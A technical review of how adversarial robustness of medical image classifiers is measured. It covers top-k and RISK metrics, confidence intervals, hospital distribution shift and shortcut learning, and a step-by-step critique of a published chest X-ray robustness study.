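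If a test label is wrong, an evaluation can count a correct answer as a successful attack. The physician interviewed by Tsai and colleagues thought that an NIH image labeled "infiltration" was normal, and that someone had mistaken muscle for disease. If a model first agreed with the label and then answered "normal" under attack, the evaluation would record a success, although this physician would prefer the second answer. If 10% of the labels for a yes-or-no finding are wrong and an attack brings measured accuracy to 0%, the model is still right about 10% of the patients. Evaluators can estimate the size of this problem by having several radiologists read a sample of the test images and reporting results separately for the images on which they all agree.

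### Top-k accuracy and the RISK score

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed two measures intended to cope with uncertain and overlapping diagnoses. The first, k-robust accuracy, takes the k findings with the highest correct labels and the k findings with the highest predicted scores, and divides the number they have in common by k:

k-accuracy = |top-k correct findings ∩ top-k predicted findings| / k

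The k-robust accuracy is the average over all attacked images. It is easiest to check on the radiograph with effusion and atelectasis but no nodule.

| | Effusion | Atelectasis | Nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score before the attack | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Score after the attack | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With k = 2, the correct pair is effusion and atelectasis. These two findings have the highest scores before the attack, so the result is 1. After the attack, atelectasis and nodule have the highest scores, so the result is ½. With k = 3, the result is always 1 because there are only three findings.

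The definition is ambiguous when k = 1, because effusion and atelectasis both have the label 1 and the sorting routine arbitrarily picks one as the correct finding. Atelectasis has the highest score after the attack, so the result is 1 if the routine picks atelectasis and 0 if it picks effusion. For k = 1, the measure matches standard accuracy only when each image has exactly one finding, although Ghamizi and colleagues state the match without this condition.

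The measure also does not use thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacked model predicts no disease in a patient who has two, and can still get a perfect result for k = 1.

Images with no finding are a bigger problem, and by Tsai and colleagues' count they make up 54% of the NIH dataset (60,361 of 112,120 images). All their labels are 0, so any k findings are equally "correct" and the sorting routine picks them arbitrarily. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a healthy chest low scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. With k = 1, the result is 1 if the routine picks the first finding in the list and 0 if it picks the last. Similarly, with k = 3 and one true finding, two of the three "correct" findings are arbitrary. Unless the evaluator removes images with fewer than k findings, the result depends partly on the order of the labels.

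Random guessing would score, on average, k divided by the number of possible findings. For models with 18 outputs, like those Ghamizi and colleagues tested, this is 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, so part of the rise in the score between them comes from the larger k alone. A sounder version would set k for each image to the number of findings present, and report false alarms on images without findings separately.

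Their second measure, RISK, is designed to be high when an attack produces findings that rarely occur together. It starts from a table of how often each pair of findings appears in the same radiograph, and inverts and normalises the counts so that rare pairs get large weights. The score multiplies the model's outputs on the attacked image by the weights for y*, the finding with the highest predicted score for the original image:

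RISK = Σⱼ scoreⱼ(attacked image) × C(y*, j)

In the example, y* is effusion. Suppose effusion appears with atelectasis in 400 radiographs and with a nodule in 100. The inverses of these counts are 1/400 and 1/100, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.2 for atelectasis and 0.8 for nodule. Effusion itself gets a weight of 0 here, although the published definition does not specify this or the scaling.

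- Before the attack, RISK is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- After the attack, RISK is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.41.

The score rises because the attack made a nodule look more likely, and nodules seldom accompany effusion in this example. But if a different attack pushed all three scores down to 0.01, RISK would be 0.01, which counts as extremely robust, even though the report would miss both of the patient's diseases. RISK therefore measures how implausible the model's answer is, not how much harm it does. An implausible answer may even be safer, because a radiologist is more likely to question it.

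RISK also depends on how high a model's scores usually are. A model that gives low scores to everything has a low RISK even without an attack, so comparisons between models should use the change from the unaltered image. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest other ways to judge how serious a confusion is, such as whether the two diseases need different treatment. A table of weights based on treatment would be closer to what doctors care about, but someone would have to create it. The two measures rank some chest X-ray models differently, as a later section describes.

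### How precise is the result?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. For a proportion p measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the opening example, robust accuracy is 20% ± 2.5 points. The attack success rate, which is based on 800 images instead of 1,000, is 75% ± 3.0 points. Estimates for rare findings are far less certain. If the model originally detected 16 cases of pneumothorax and the attack hides 12 of them, the rate is also 75%, but the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 51% to 90%. The simple formula behind the ± margins also fails near 0% and 100%, where many attack results lie.

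Both methods assume that each image comes from a different patient. The NIH collection has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. Attacks on two X-rays of the same chest tend to succeed or fail together, so the second X-ray adds less information than one from a new patient would. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If m is 3.6 and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2.3. A test on 1,000 images then gives about as much information as a test on 430 independent ones, and the interval of ± 2.5 points becomes ± 3.8. Microscope studies have the same problem, because they cut many small tiles from each patient's slide. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues calculated success rates from 450 tiles drawn at random from 249 patients, so some patients must have contributed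 more than one.

The bootstrap handles repeated images without any formula for ρ:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Take all the images of each patient drawn, and calculate the metric.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling patients to estimate uncertainty works for AUROC and multi-label measures as well as for simple proportions, but it covers only the choice of patients, not the variation between training runs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained each network five times and described the transformer as significantly more robust than the ResNet on kidney cancer at all three small attack budgets. The p-values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, so the first does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

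When two models are tested on the same images, comparing their results image by image is usually more precise than checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. Suppose that, under attack, model A classifies 220 of 1,000 images correctly and model B classifies 200 correctly.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 195 | 25 | 5 | 2.0 points (0.9 to 3.1) |
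| Case 2 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 2.0 points (−0.9 to 4.9) |

The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first provides good evidence that A is more robust. If a study publishes only the totals, readers cannot tell which case applies. To allow for repeated images here too, the evaluator can draw patients as above and calculate the difference between the models each time.

Attack success rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate is calculated only on the images it originally classified correctly. A weak model may classify only the easy images correctly, and those may also be the hardest to attack. Evaluators can restrict the comparison to images that both models originally classified correctly, or compare robust accuracy on the full test set.

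Comparing many models also produces false differences. Seven networks make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally robust, about one pair would be expected to differ significantly at the 5% level. Testing many configurations does not prevent this. The 3,500 configurations in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reuse the same seven networks and four sets of images, so they provide much less evidence than 3,500 independent experiments would.

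## Clinical data shift: why one test set is not enough

The images a classifier receives can change without an attack. A hospital may replace its scanner, a patient may move during the exposure, or a developer may sell the software to a hospital with older and sicker patients. Accuracy under attack on one test set is a poor predictor of accuracy after such changes.

### Three kinds of change

| Kind of change | What determines it | What a test measures |
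|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | An attacker's search within a budget | Whether any permitted change causes an error |
| Random corruption | Chance, such as blur, noise or poor exposure | How often such changes cause an error |
| Distribution shift | Different scanners, patients and labelling habits | Performance on images from somewhere else |

Attacks and random corruptions change an existing test image but not its correct label. Distribution shift introduces new patients, with different rates of disease and sometimes different label definitions.

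A model can withstand one kind of change and fail on another. The table compares the three-pixel model from earlier with a second model on the image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50). The finding is present in this image, so a positive logit is correct.

| Logit formula | Original | Worst change of 0.05 per pixel | Every pixel darker by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

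The first model's weights have mixed signs, so their effects largely cancel when all the pixels darken together. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker moves each pixel in whichever direction does harm. The second model's smaller weights protect it from the attack, but they all have the same sign, so a darker exposure lowers every term.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for radiology work at outside hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used images from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. The table gives the networks' AUROC.

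| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In roughly three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly, and ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

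Networks can easily learn to identify the hospital an image came from. One network did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals.

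| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The training sets with the best and worst results on the internal test swapped ranks in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise (the true value for the 0.641 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73), but the pattern across the five rows is hard to attribute to chance.

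The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied an extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design by combining 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images. Their network lost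 half its predictive performance on images from Spain, and simpler networks did no better.

In a test of what the network used, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the positive image's logit by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. A drop of 5.63 would take a score from 0.95 to 0.06. Moving a side marker doesn't change the patient's disease, so if it changes the model's prediction, the result is an adversarial example that anyone with basic image software could make.

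Not every COVID-19 classifier failed like this. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later images from the model's home hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. But at a fixed threshold, the model detected only about half of the cases in each dataset.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works at both. Doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a network that relies on drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Comparing performance on images with and without drains tests for this directly. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) did this for classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On NIH images, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without,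 so the classifier probably relied on them only a little.

### When the labels change

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that the main problem is a shift in the labels, not in the images. They trained networks on each of four large chest X-ray collections and tested them on the others. Predictions transferred best for enlarged hearts, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and effusion, and worst for infiltration, where they were inverted between the NIH and PadChest collections.

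They argue that a change in the images alone would not explain why more than half of the findings transfer well while the rest behave erratically. This is suggestive, but a new scanner could produce the same pattern by blurring a faint infiltration while leaving a large heart obvious. The relabelling evidence is stronger. When other groups relabelled NIH images, agreement with the original labels was as low as an F1 score of 10% for pneumonia. A network can hardly predict "pneumonia" consistently across hospitals if each hospital applies the label to different kinds of images.

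Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not retrain a model on a hospital's own data, because the model may only learn local labelling habits. They suggest naming each output after the dataset used to train it, as in "NIH Pneumonia". When a robustness test uses data from an outside hospital, some of the model's errors, with or without an attack, are therefore disagreements about how to define a label.

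### Recent results from outside hospitals

External testing was rare for years. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which included external testing. The external tests that now exist give conflicting estimates of how much performance models lose.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had agreed on the labels. Each row of the table compares AUROC on the same findings.

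| Comparison | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH → Stanford, eight findings | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.844 → 0.803 |
| NIH → Hanoi, ten findings | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.817 → 0.886 |

The scores probably rose in Hanoi because the labels there are cleaner. The networks may have performed just as well on NIH patients, but wrong labels lowered their scores.

Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. With thresholds chosen on NIH images, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH and 0.8% (1 of 121) at Stanford. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The AUROC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so each network made a different mix of errors at each hospital.

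Too few detected cases can ruin an attack evaluation. At Stanford, the classifier detected only one case of edema, so the success rate of an attack that tries to hide edema can only be 0% or 100%.

Heat maps of influential pixels can help expose a shortcut that runs through a whole dataset, but they are a poor guide to whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find the side markers, and concluded that such explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps reveal individual errors. Adding a measure of how much each map focused on the chest never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUROC over the model's confidence alone.

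*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a small drop in mean AUROC, from 0.994 on internal test data to 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals. Sensitivity at the fixed threshold again fell. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports much larger drops. Its seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on internal test data but 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, which is close to chance.

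Differences between the hospitals alone cannot explain that collapse. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested the same transfer, from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, and its networks lost only 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points. Rafferty and Rajan used a single X-ray view, discarded many images to balance the classes and ran everything with one random seed. A mismatch in how they prepared the images or aligned the labels could also be responsible.

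Even so, two of their networks show how little a home ranking may be worth. Both learned from MIMIC-CXR, and the table gives AUROC.

| Network | MIMIC-CXR (home) | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.893 | 0.510 | 0.475 | 0.725 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.760 | 0.582 | 0.741 | 0.700 |

Of the seven models, EfficientNetV2-S performed best and ConvNeXt-B worst on test images from the same source as the training data, but on NIH images their ranks were reversed.

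### Fragile features

Adversarial examples and distribution shift may share a cause. A network can learn patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images, but a tiny change can turn these patterns into evidence for a different class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* isolates such fragile patterns and tests how much they contribute on five MedMNIST tasks.

1. Train a network on the original images.
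2. For each training image it classifies correctly, pick a class at random and run PGD for 100 steps at ε = 4/255 until the network predicts that class.
3. Label the altered image with the random class. A specialist would see a normal training image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

In step 4, the visible anatomy no longer matches the labels, so the new network can succeed only by using the fragile patterns. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2% on PathMNIST and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. The new networks also beat guessing on the other three tasks.

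The researchers also did the reverse, using TRADES to discourage the network from using fragile patterns. The table shows balanced accuracy for the adversarially trained networks, with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. No network that used fragile patterns kept more than 0.04% balanced accuracy under attack.

| Task | Images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue | 76.08% | 57.45% |
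| PneumoniaMNIST | Children's chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST have two classes each, so their figures depend on how the researchers adapted AutoAttack.

The distribution shift tests used MedMNIST-C, a copy of the test sets with added blur, noise, compression, contrast changes and other corruptions. The results are averages over all the corruptions.

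| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, clean | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 points on clean PathMNIST images and raised it by 21 points on corrupted ones. On these figures, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 37% of PathMNIST images, or 24% of OctMNIST images, are as corrupted as those in MedMNIST-C, and few hospitals would accept that many poor images.

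PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Adversarial training did not give the best result on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on fragile patterns also performed well on them. Blur or noise therefore does not always destroy a pattern that an attacker can reverse.

The study has other limits. It used one family of convolutional networks on images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the corruptions were synthetic. The ordinary networks were not trained on corrupted images, although doing so might bring the same benefit with fewer resources.

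### Adversarial training at a real outside hospital

The best direct test uses CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals, to test whether a network can detect breast cancer that has spread. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports accuracy under AutoAttack on images from the hospitals that supplied the training images and from one that did not.

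| Training | Source hospitals, attacked | Unseen hospital, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 61% |

Most of the robustness carried over to the unseen hospital, but testing only on images from the source hospitals would have overstated it by 22 points. Accuracy on unaltered images from the unseen hospital stayed high. The paper suggests that differences between hospitals in this collection resemble small pixel changes, which adversarial training prepares a network for.

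In the kidney cancer study described earlier, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested on slides from another hospital. Adversarial training made both networks far more robust to attacks on these slides, but slightly lowered their AUROC without an attack. Adversarial training therefore protected against attacks in both tissue studies, as it did in the MedMNIST results. However, the kidney study showed none of the gain on shifted images seen with MedMNIST-C.

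Adversarial training may not help with shifts that look nothing like small pixel changes. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarially trained X-ray classifiers gave much less reliable probabilities after an artificial increase in contrast. Increasing the contrast changes many pixel values by large amounts in a coordinated pattern, and the perturbation budget and attack used in training don't cover such changes.

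A single result on CAMELYON17 also deserves caution, because *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy at the dataset's unseen hospital varied widely between models, even when each model's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs. There seems to be no comparable test of adversarially trained chest X-ray models at a real outside hospital.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) improved results at new hospitals with a method it calls adversarial training, but the method involves no adversarial examples. It trains a classifier so that its output does not reveal the view from which the X-ray was taken.

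### Probabilistic robustness

A worst-case test finds out whether any harmful change exists within the budget, however rare. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave the model's answer correct:

R(x, γ) = E[ I( f(x + δ) = y ) ], with δ drawn at random from P(δ | x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here f is the model, γ is the largest change allowed, and P is the assumed distribution of changes. I is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the random changes. In practice, an evaluator draws many changes, counts the correct answers and averages over the test images.

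*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applied this to PathMNIST with six kinds of corruption. The table shows the results for four of them, with brightness split in two.

| Network | Out of focus | Motion blur | Saturation | Brighter | Darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 40.2% | 77.0% | 62.8% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.3% | 40.7% | 76.9% | 67.9% | 77.0% |

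ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly, and motion blur lowered its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the unaltered images but hardly better under motion blur.

The case for this measure is that hospitals see blurred scans every day, while nobody has publicly documented an adversarial attack on a classifier in clinical use. A worst-case test also doesn't distinguish a model that fails on one change in a billion from one that fails on half of them, and a hospital that has to accept some risk would want to know the difference.

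The main objection is that the result depends on the assumed distribution. The first three-pixel model in this section fails under a worst-case attack with a budget of 0.05. Its probabilistic robustness on the same image, with the same limit, could be any of these:

| Random change | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|
| Each pixel moves by exactly 0.05, up or down | 75% |
| Each pixel moves independently by a random amount up to 0.05 | 89% |
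| All pixels brighten or darken together by up to 0.05 | 100% |

An evaluator could choose the distribution that makes the model score best. It would be better to base the choice on measurements, such as repeated scans of a test object on the hospital's own machines. The PathMNIST corruptions are plausible, but the paper adapted them from general computer vision instead of measuring how often each occurs in a pathology department.

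The measure also poorly predicts what an attacker could do. In the first section's linear model with 224 × 224 pixels, a random change of one grey level per pixel typically shifts the logit by 0.009, while one chosen by an attacker shifts it by about 2. If the logit starts at 1, random testing would show nearly 100% robustness, but an attacker with the weights would succeed every time. An attacker without the weights may only need to keep trying random changes. If 1% of them cause an error, someone who can check the model's answers has a 63% chance of finding a change that works in 100 tries.

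Probabilistic robustness suits questions about image quality, and worst-case testing suits questions about attackers. Both alter images from one test set, so neither measures how the model performs on another hospital's patients.

### Home and outside data, with and without an attack

A two-by-two design tests every model on home and outside images, each with and without an attack. The invented results below show the share of images that three models classify correctly.

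| Model | Home, no attack | Home, attacked | Outside, no attack | Outside, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% | 70% | 25% |
| B | 88% | 52% | 84% | 45% |
| C | 85% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

Testing only on home data would favor model A, which ranks first there with and without an attack. At the outside hospital, B ranks first in both conditions and A ranks last under attack. The attack lowers A's score by 32 points at home and 45 outside, and B's by 36 at home and 39 outside, so A's robustness advantage at home did not carry over to the outside hospital.

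All four cells are necessary. Without the column for unattacked outside images, readers could not tell how much of A's fall to 25% comes from the new hospital and how much from the attack. Reporting only attack success rates would also be misleading. Model C misclassifies 45% of the outside hospital's patients without any attack, yet it would look the most robust because its attack success rate there is 20%, against 46% for B and 64% for A.

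Comparing robustness across hospitals only works if the hospital is the main difference between the tests. Each test should use the same attack strength, the same perturbation budget in the scan's original units, and the same image preprocessing. Decision thresholds should stay as they were set at the original hospital, because a newly installed product would use them unchanged. Reporting AUROC as well would show whether the model still ranks positive cases above negative ones. Patients in the external test set must not appear in the training data, which rules out testing an NIH-trained model on the RSNA pneumonia dataset, because its images come from the NIH collection. Training each model several times would show whether a reversal in which model is more robust is larger than chance variation.

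Robust accuracy can differ between hospitals just because their disease rates differ. Suppose that, under attack, a model correctly classifies 30% of patients with a finding and 70% of those without it at both hospitals. If 10% of patients have the finding at the home hospital and 40% have it at the outside hospital, robust accuracy falls from 66% to 54%, although the model is equally robust at both. Reporting robust accuracy separately for patients with and without the finding avoids this problem.

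## A chest X-ray study checked step by step

Ghamizi and colleagues criticised earlier studies of chest X-ray classifiers and ran their own experiment, which varied the training data, the test data and the network. They describe it as the largest of its kind. Some of its results are strange. The explanations below are inferences from the published tables, and only a re-run could confirm them.

### What they did and found

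They attacked six DenseNet-121 networks. Five were each trained on a single dataset, and the sixth on a mixture of NIH, CheXpert and PadChest. The single-dataset networks came pretrained from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library of chest X-ray datasets and models. They also used a ResNet-50 trained on the mixture to compare architectures. Every network has 18 outputs, one per finding, including findings that its training data did not label.

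The researchers tested on 5,120 randomly chosen images from each of NIH, CheXpert and PadChest. Their main attack was PGD with 25 steps at ε = 1/255. They tested no defended model and report no AutoAttack results, although they criticize other studies on both points in their own review.

The table gives k-robust accuracy on NIH images, in per cent. "Top-1" and "top-3" mean k = 1 and k = 3. The transfer columns give the range of results when each of the other five networks is used as the surrogate.

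| Training data | Top-1, white-box | Top-1, transfer | Top-3, white-box | Top-3, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78 | 15.66–15.81 | 21.41 | 21.59–21.75 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 1.31–1.38 | 6.28 | 6.09–6.41 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 9.00–9.97 | 34.94 | 34.88–35.41 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 | 8.00–8.47 | 27.94 | 27.00–27.47 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 7.09–7.28 | 21.16 | 26.06–27.62 |
| Mixture | 4.78 | 2.25–2.53 | 32.12 | 36.12–36.78 |

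Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the NIH model is ten times more robust than the CheXpert model. However, the ranking depends on the score used. Under white-box attack, the NIH model ranks first on top-1 and the PadChest model ranks first on top-3.

The test images matter too. The next table gives top-1 and then top-3 scores under white-box attack.

| Model | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images |
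|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78 / 21.41 | 34.38 / 43.03 | 3.31 / 13.88 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 / 6.28 | 0.88 / 9.03 | 1.31 / 19.47 |
| PadChest | 8.25 / 34.94 | 11.78 / 22.66 | 12.06 / 53.59 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 / 27.94 | 5.72 / 40.84 | 17.47 / 49.25 |
| RSNA | 8.09 / 21.16 | 5.38 / 17.00 | 7.22 / 16.38 |
| Mixture, DenseNet-121 | 4.78 / 32.12 | 5.56 / 19.09 | 8.62 / 37.69 |
| Mixture, ResNet-50 | 3.31 / 22.25 | 2.56 / 30.91 | 11.44 / 39.31 |

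The DenseNet has a higher top-1 score than the ResNet on NIH and CheXpert images and a lower one on PadChest images. The paper also says that CheXpert images are the most vulnerable for every model except the NIH one, but among the six DenseNets, they give the lowest score for only three models on top-1 and two on top-3.

### Which gaps are larger than sampling noise?

With 5,120 images, the 95% interval is ± 0.94 points around the NIH model's 13.78% and ± 0.35 points around the CheXpert model's 1.62%, so the gap between them is larger than sampling noise would explain. The PadChest, MIMIC-CXR and RSNA models score within 0.2 points of one another, with margins of ± 0.75, so their order isn't meaningful. The top-1 gaps between DenseNet and ResNet on the three collections are 1.5 (± 0.8), 3.0 (± 0.8) and 2.8 (± 1.2) points, so all three exceed sampling noise.

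These intervals assume one image per patient, which is probably right because the experiment follows the protocol of Cohen and colleagues, who kept one front view of each patient. The intervals do not include variation between training runs, and the study compares only one network of each architecture.

Every score in the two tables is also a multiple of 1/32 of a percentage point, allowing for rounding to two decimals, which would not normally happen with 5,120 images. This pattern would appear if the code split the images into 32 batches of 160 and rounded each batch's score to a whole per cent. That rounding would typically add an error of about 0.05 points, and some differences between surrogates are no larger than that.

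### A white-box attack that loses to transfer

A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one, but against the mixture model it did less. The model's top-1 score was 4.78% under white-box attack and at most 2.53% under transfer, a gap about three times the margin of error. On at least 115 of the 5,120 images, therefore, the attack computed on the model itself failed while one computed on a different model succeeded.

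The choice of surrogate also made almost no difference. Against the NIH model, the five surrogates gave top-1 scores between 15.66% and 15.81%, a spread of about eight images. Other studies found much larger differences. In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) attacked a DenseNet-121 that detects six CheXpert labels, using PGD with a very large budget of 0.3. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.03 under white-box attack, to 0.16 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and only to 0.55 with an Inception-v3 surrogate.

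The transferred attacks may have had almost no effect, which would explain both oddities. The transfer columns would then be close to the scores on unaltered images. If so, the NIH model would have scored about 15.7% before any attack, and the white-box attack would have overturned only about one in eight of its correct answers. By contrast, Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD at the same nominal budget and reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on NIH images to 0%.

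A mismatch of scale could make an attack this weak. The models that Cohen and colleagues built take pixel values from −1,024 to 1,024, so one grey level is about 8 units. If the attack code added 1/255 directly to those values, it changed each pixel by about 1/2,000 of a grey level. The paper does not give the scale, but the attack clearly worked better at larger budgets. That counts against this explanation, because even 4/255 would be only about 1/500 of a grey level.

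### A score that rises with the budget

Ghamizi and colleagues also varied the budget. As ε increased from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the top-3 score fell from 34.56% to 13%, but the top-1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. As explained earlier, the worst-case score cannot rise as the budget grows. They call the top-1 increase unexpected and suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

Too few steps could explain a score that stops falling. It is a poor explanation for one that doubles while the other drops by more than half, since the top-3 result suggests that the attack was getting stronger. The paper does not name the model in this test, but the numbers line up with those of the mixture model:

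| | Transfer, 1/255 | White-box, 0.5/255 | White-box, 1/255 | White-box, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 2.25–2.53% | 3.84% | 4.78% | 8.06% |
| Top-3 | 36.12–36.78% | 34.56% | 32.12% | 13% |

If the transfer column is close to the clean score, the top-1 score rises steadily as the attack gets stronger. This can happen when a model has very few correct matches before the attack. Suppose the highest-scoring finding matches the "correct" one on 24 of 1,000 images, and an attack shuffles the findings at random on half of the images. The attack breaks about 12 of the 24 matches, but one in 18 of the 488 shuffled images that were wrong before now matches by chance, which adds 27 matches. The score rises from 2.4% to 3.9%.

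The summed loss may also contribute, because it can increase while the top-ranked finding stays correct. More steps would not fix either problem.

### The missing clean score

The k-accuracy on unaltered images would settle this, but neither the preprint nor the published version gives it. Both report only that every model has an average AUROC above 0.79.

The AUROC can't replace the missing top-1 score. It measures how well a network ranks different images on the same finding, whereas top-1 depends on which finding the network scores highest in each image. A network that always gave its highest score to lung opacity could still have an excellent AUROC for every finding, but its top-1 score on NIH images would be close to zero because the NIH collection has no label for lung opacity.

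Clean scores are likely to be low. The NIH subset that Cohen and colleagues used has 30,805 images and 12,922 positive labels, so at least 58% of the images have no finding. The "correct" top finding for those images is arbitrary, so a perfect classifier would score at most about 42%, plus a few chance matches.

The training labels further limit the scores some models can reach. CheXpert has no labels for infiltration, mass, nodule, emphysema, fibrosis, hernia or pleural thickening, which make up 64% of the positive NIH labels. A model trained only on CheXpert never learned to predict them. Its score of 1.62% may mainly reflect this mismatch in labels, and the tenfold gap in "robustness" could have existed before anyone altered an image.

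The RSNA model is the clearest case. Its training data label only lung opacity and pneumonia. NIH images have no lung opacity label, and only 0.5% are positive for pneumonia. Yet the model scores 7% to 8% on NIH images under attack. Correct diagnoses by its two trained outputs can explain very little of that score.

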